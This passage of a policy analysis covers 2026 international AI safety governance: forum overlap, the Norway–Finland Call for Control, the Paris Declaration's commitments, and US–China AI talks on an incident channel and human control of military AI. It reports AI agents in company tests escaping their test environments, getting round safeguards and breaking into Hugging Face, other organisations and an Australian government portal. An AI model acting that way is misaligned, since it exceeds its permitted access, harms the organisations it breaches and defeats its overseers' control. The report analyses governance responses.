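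Overlap between forums therefore protects best against failures specific to one forum, such as a budget cut or a host with other priorities, as in Paris. It protects much less against a breakdown between the two largest powers, because even ten forums can do little about a problem that needs both powers if they all leave one out.

### When one more forum helps

A new safety forum would reduce fragmentation if it took over work that existing bodies do badly and let them stop doing it. For example, the AI summits could hand it frontier risks and keep access and jobs. But the new forum would add to fragmentation if every older forum carried on as before, because officials would have another meeting to prepare for. A fairly good way to tell which has happened is to ask which meetings a government could now skip.

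Membership matters just as much. A forum with both the United States and China would fill the gap in the table. The case for Pax Silica's proposed group on AI security is more doubtful. Six of the ten San Francisco signatories already belong to the institutes' network. The group will have its own work if it deals with chip factories and power supplies, but if it starts testing models, it will duplicate the network's work for those six and still not include China. WAICO would duplicate little by training officials in countries that other forums neglect, but rather more by writing its own technical standards.

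Some links between forums would take little effort to build, and the easiest is a shared set of definitions. If ten forums each define an incident differently, reconciling the definitions with one another means working through 45 pairs, whereas translating each into a common definition takes only ten translations. The OECD already has a classification of incidents, and the G7 encourages its use in some of its work. Chinese policy has also adopted the international safety reports' division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. China may accept a common vocabulary more readily from scientists than from the OECD, since it is not an OECD member.

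Forums could also coordinate their calendars. The UN's second Dialogue, in May 2027, comes a month before the Geneva AI summit. Officials could discuss a draft on incident reporting with all UN members in New York, then take the objections to the smaller group in Geneva. This would give poorer countries a chance to influence the text before the powerful ones finish it. One participant in the July discussion thought the UN could be most useful by coordinating existing bodies instead of creating new ones.

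Exchanging observers would be harder to arrange but more valuable. WAICO's Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, so the United States could observe its work without joining. In return, the institutes' network could let Chinese technical bodies attend its meetings. Kenya's officials already deal with both bodies and could take the network's testing methods to Shanghai without the United States or China having to admit the other.

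## New safety declarations and US–China talks, May to December 2026

In July 2026, while states were signing the WAICO agreement, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Experts at Bletchley had feared loss of control from future models. Leaders could now point to real cases, and some did so in a joint declaration about two months after OpenAI's disclosure.

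### The Call for Control

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and Alexander Stubb of Finland published a short appeal on frontier AI. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders cited AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, and they made three demands:

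1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

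The Call's word "mandatory" goes further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but the leaders address that demand to companies and do not promise to pass the law needed to make tests mandatory. The third demand resembles a much weaker version of the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed. The leaders do not ask anyone to slow down, and their institution would convene states when a model crossed a threshold, whereas the treaty's inspectors could order a pause. The institution would also need agreed thresholds, which the ministers in Seoul had hoped to settle by early 2025.

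Twenty countries signed the Call at launch, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Call has 22 signatures because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Press reports have counted 20, 21 and 22 countries. Ten of the 20 had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and no Latin American leader signed.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent from the Call, which therefore covered hardly any frontier developers. The Finnish presidency left the Call open to other leaders. The United Kingdom, France and Japan later signed a declaration in Paris that mentions it favourably, but signing the declaration did not mean joining the Call.

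Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. He argued that governments are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He told reporters that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the American government could already enforce European AI law and the laws against hacking, and make developers liable. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, he predicted that the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

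He is right that enforcement need not wait for a treaty. Von der Leyen signed the Call as head of the body that enforces the EU's AI Act, so for her, at least, supporting the Call is compatible with enforcing existing law. But hacking laws are mostly aimed at people who intend to break in, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that a company intended what its agents did in a test. European and American laws also apply to Chinese developers only to the extent that they do business in Europe or the United States. Existing law could do a good deal to hold the companies behind the known incidents accountable, but much less to restrain a race between countries.

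The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after the Call. Altman and Amodei briefed the Council, according to the Associated Press. The meeting raised the problem directly with the United States and China, which had both stayed out of the Call but have permanent seats on the Council.

### Who signed the Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron convened a more ambitious meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. It followed a conversation between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June. About 50 people took part, some by video. Besides Macron, they included the leaders of eight countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

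The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four research and campaign groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

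According to the Canadian page, its list was still being updated, and all three of the added countries had attended, so the right number of states is almost certainly nine. Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list and would be the tenth if that omission is a mistake. The figure of seven companies in early reports is the number whose executives took part in the meeting, not the number that signed.

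Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but none of them is on either Paris list, and neither is any Chinese company. China did not sign, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part. ABC Color's account of the meeting mentions no Chinese official, and it is unclear whether France invited one.

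### What the Paris Declaration commits them to

The signatories call for "tangible and immediate results", but they set no dates. Their commitments vary a good deal in strength.

| Subject | What the signatories wrote | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | They commit to establishing one that builds on existing frameworks | Whether a framework appears |
| Test results | They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Whether the repository opens, but not what they have left out |
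| Outside evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers commit to having them, including during training and internal use | Very little without access to the company's systems |
| Incident reports | They "recognize the value" of stronger reporting | Very little |
| Whistleblower channels | Policymakers commit to offering them | Whether each government opens one |

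The evaluation framework is meant to focus on loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories give the network of AI safety institutes a role in this, but only four of its ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) signed the declaration, so the signatories cannot simply assign it the work. The repository is the most useful promise in this part, but each signatory can withhold those of its findings it considers too sensitive to publish, which will usually include the most worrying ones.

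In the declaration's strongest sentence, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. How much this requires depends on the authority, and a company has nothing to comply with in a country that has neither set nor recognised any standards. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which this wording allows.

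Developers also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. A second qualification limits their support for outside evaluation to what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets an outside group run a few tests could carry on as before.

The developers' Paris promise about shutdown mechanisms usefully extends to training and internal use. The July attack came from agents in a test, which a rule limited to released products would not have covered. But the promise covers only operations within the developers' control, so it does nothing about a model that people have already downloaded. It also requires a company to be able to stop a model but doesn't specify when the company must do so, as the Seoul commitments at least tried to, so a company could keep the promise by building a shutdown mechanism and never using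 it.

The developers promise nothing specific about downloadable models. They acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", altering a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and say that addressing this is important while preserving the benefits of open models. Mistral and Hugging Face both depend on open models, which may explain why the developers balance the risk against the benefits. Policymakers likewise only "recognize the need" for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

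The part on incidents is the most disappointing, given what prompted the meeting. In its opening line, all the signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the details are much more cautious. The signatories see value in agreeing how to classify incidents, in sharing timely information about serious ones, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French presidency's summary, as reported by ABC Color, describes this last point as a plan to study the creation of such a mechanism. The signatories have committed to even less, because they might explore the question and decide that no mechanism is needed.

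The signatory governments' firmest promise to whistleblowers is to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Outsiders can check whether Canada or Norway has opened such a channel. However, opening a channel won't be enough to protect people from being sued or dismissed, and most of the relevant employees work in the United States, which did not sign.

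The two official texts also differ by one word. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the Dutch version adds "verification" without specifying who would verify the signatories' conduct.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The text contains no threshold, deadline, penalty or procedure for reviewing progress. In some respects it is weaker than the Seoul agreement, which required companies to publish a framework by a certain date. But it adds the public repository, the extension of shutdown mechanisms to internal use and the whistleblower channels, none of which the Seoul companies had promised.

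Macron's government had sidelined frontier safety in February 2025, but he had now held a meeting almost entirely about it. The incidents are the most obvious reason for the change. The agenda was shorter than in 2025, and Britain, which had not signed then, signed this time. The United States again did not sign.

### From Geneva to Beijing and Washington

While Macron was gathering signatures, the United States and China were holding talks. Their earlier talks had a poor record. The meeting in Geneva in May 2024 was unproductive, though Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had planned a second round on AI, but it never reached the agenda after Donald Trump took office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

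Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to launch government talks on AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He also insisted that the United States could hold talks because it was ahead, and spoke of putting American values into AI models and spreading them to the rest of the world. Beijing had little reason to like that last aim, but it could accept working with the United States against criminals and terrorists.

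During the visit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip though not the best, for a total of up to about 750,000. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, partly because the American conditions included a share of the revenue and testing on American soil, which China feared could allow tampering. The Fudan analysis calls chips the easiest test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks to verify, which is fair because deliveries can be counted.

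The first exchange on AI took place in September, during consultations on trade. Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng, who also led the trade negotiations, were in charge. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as candid, in-depth and constructive, which are standard diplomatic terms. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, calls it the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although officials had met in Geneva in 2024. The new talks therefore seem to have started over.

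A few days later Xi came to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. The White House said the two sides would meet again for the dialogue by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

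Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would rather not open its work to China while it was leading, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This rules out any mutual slowdown for now, though the two governments might still telephone each other about an accident.

### What an incident channel has to settle

Both governments left the difficult details for later. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the line. An incident might be a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and thinks it unclear how one government would assure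 the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

Suppose AI agents that an American company is testing enter the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The company has to notice and tell the American government, which may take days if no law sets a deadline. An official in Washington then has to decide whether this counts as an incident and whom to call in Beijing. The Americans tell the Chinese official who answers that it was an accident, but an attacker would say the same. To be convincing, they might have to share records of what the agents did, which could reveal how the company builds and tests its models.

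The channel would still be useful if the call came before Chinese investigators found the intruders, because an attacker would rarely give a warning, so speed matters more than detail. The two governments could agree on a deadline and a contact office without reaching any agreement on chips or the pace of development.

After talking to a Chinese negotiator, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) listed three subjects for the November US–China talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: what counts as a major risk; which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and with what consequences for failing to report; and how to let more countries be heard. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that Washington might move slowly and that California could try out cooperation first.

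Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, argues that the US and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had expressed a similar idea on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is easier than Abiri's proposal because neither country has to require anything of developers.

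### Shenzhen and after

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing objected, but the meeting went ahead at the APEC summit in Shenzhen and lasted about an hour. Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

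The main result on AI came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. The agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

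It is hard to know how much was agreed. No written statement includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The same article asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise clearly fails the second test, because one side described it on television and the other has not repeated it.

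The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting, and the United States still opposed a binding agreement. It was evidently willing to make a spoken promise to China but not to put the same promise in a treaty with 128 parties.

United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published a result. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, their fourth meeting of the year.

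The talks have at least survived a serious dispute over chips. Eight days after the new American rule, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other important minerals. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets the extension as a sign that China wants to keep the trade truce for now. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because Bessent and He manage both trade and AI, the AI dialogue may not last long if the truce collapses.

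### Two parties or many

In 2026, the United States and China moved little or no faster than larger groups of countries. They announced an incident channel four months after the Beijing summit, and it was still not working in mid-November. Norway and Finland had their Call ready about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and France took under five months to get from the Évian meeting to the Paris Declaration. Declarations are easier to produce than working channels, but the two-party talks had also lost more than two years between the Geneva meeting and the first exchange in September 2026. This was in large part because the United States changed presidents, and a single election would be unlikely to stop a forum with twenty members.

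The US–China talks and the Paris declaration differ more in content than in speed. Washington and Beijing can discuss subjects that most AI forums avoid, such as military decisions and accidents that look like attacks, and no group can settle these issues without the two governments. But they have published almost nothing that a citizen, a company or another government could use. The Paris signatories dealt with public test results, whistleblowers and liability for damage, which matter a lot to people outside the two governments but would be unlikely subjects for a meeting between them.

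Countries outside the US–China talks also have a stake in them. AFP's account of the OpenAI incidents, in The Straits Times' preview of the November talks, reported that the company's agents had also broken into an Australian government data portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, nor would it help any other country whose networks an American or Chinese system enters by mistake.

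The rivalry can also affect other countries directly. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, the American rule of 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Shipments to Singapore would apparently still need licences even though it signed the Call for Control and belongs to Pax Silica.

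The two-party talks could do more for other countries even without admitting them. The United States and China could publish any definition of a serious incident they agree on, and warn affected states when one occurs. The Call asks for shared incident reports, and the Paris signatories are already interested in classifying incidents, so some countries would use the definition. This seems the most practical way to connect the two efforts, though neither government has offered to do it.

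British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Stanciuc's report on the Call. In November, Libnanews reported that he intended to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions. The G20 is much more inclusive than a two-party channel but has far fewer members than the UN.

The G20 covers the whole world economy, so Burnham would have to protect time for frontier safety from other topics. It also works by consensus, and Trump told his hosts in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Members might accept a modest text on incident reporting, but they probably would not agree on thresholds or verification. The presidency also lasts only a year.

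### How the predictions of 2025 have fared

Lucia Velasco and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected a narrower focus to make American participation easier. The evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts this. The United States signed the very broad New Delhi text in February, but it signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration, which both deal almost entirely with frontier safety. The prediction may still be partly right, because the Call asks UN members to consider a new institution and the Paris text calls for a "regulatory framework", and either phrase would put off this administration whatever the scope. The United States might be more likely to sign a narrow text without such language, but that text would have to be even weaker.

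The United States did agree to a specific measure with China, the incident channel, but its officials negotiated it alongside tariffs, coal and farm goods. The most concrete American concession on AI safety in 2026 therefore came from talks that involved only two countries but had one of the broadest agendas. This is roughly what Koremenos and colleagues would expect of issue linkage, although there is no sign that either side exchanged a promise on AI for one on trade.

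Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction about incidents has done better. The suggested deadline was a year, but the Call appeared in about two months and cites the incidents as a reason to act. The evidence is weaker for the US and China, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start talks, before the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier that spring, Bessent had been impressed by what he called "a step change in the power of one large language model". The new models' abilities may have been enough to start the talks, and the incidents may have given them a more definite subject.

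Neither result of the talks so far is specifically about criminals or terrorists, although rivals were expected to cooperate against such groups first and Bessent presented the talks that way in May. The September channel is for incidents of any kind, and the November understanding is about the two countries' own armed forces. Both concern the danger that one country will misread or lose control of something and harm the other. The two governments may share a stronger interest in preventing that than in preventing misuse by third parties, since each can do the other far more damage than any criminal or terrorist group can.

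There was no broad AI summit between May and December to test the warning that mixed agendas weaken the results. The Paris Declaration shows that a narrow agenda can also produce weak promises, because each signatory still has to accept the wording. The prediction about senior people looks sounder. A meeting on frontier safety alone attracted nine national leaders, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the president of Microsoft, though many of them joined by video, which takes an hour or two and doesn't require a flight to Paris.

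In November 2025, outside the debate on summits, Bengio and others urged "mid-sized economies" to develop advanced AI together, and warned that countries without their own models or hardware would have to choose "between dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). A year later many such countries were acting together. So far they have asked for oversight of other countries' models, which gives them more of a voice but leaves them just as dependent on the companies they want to oversee.
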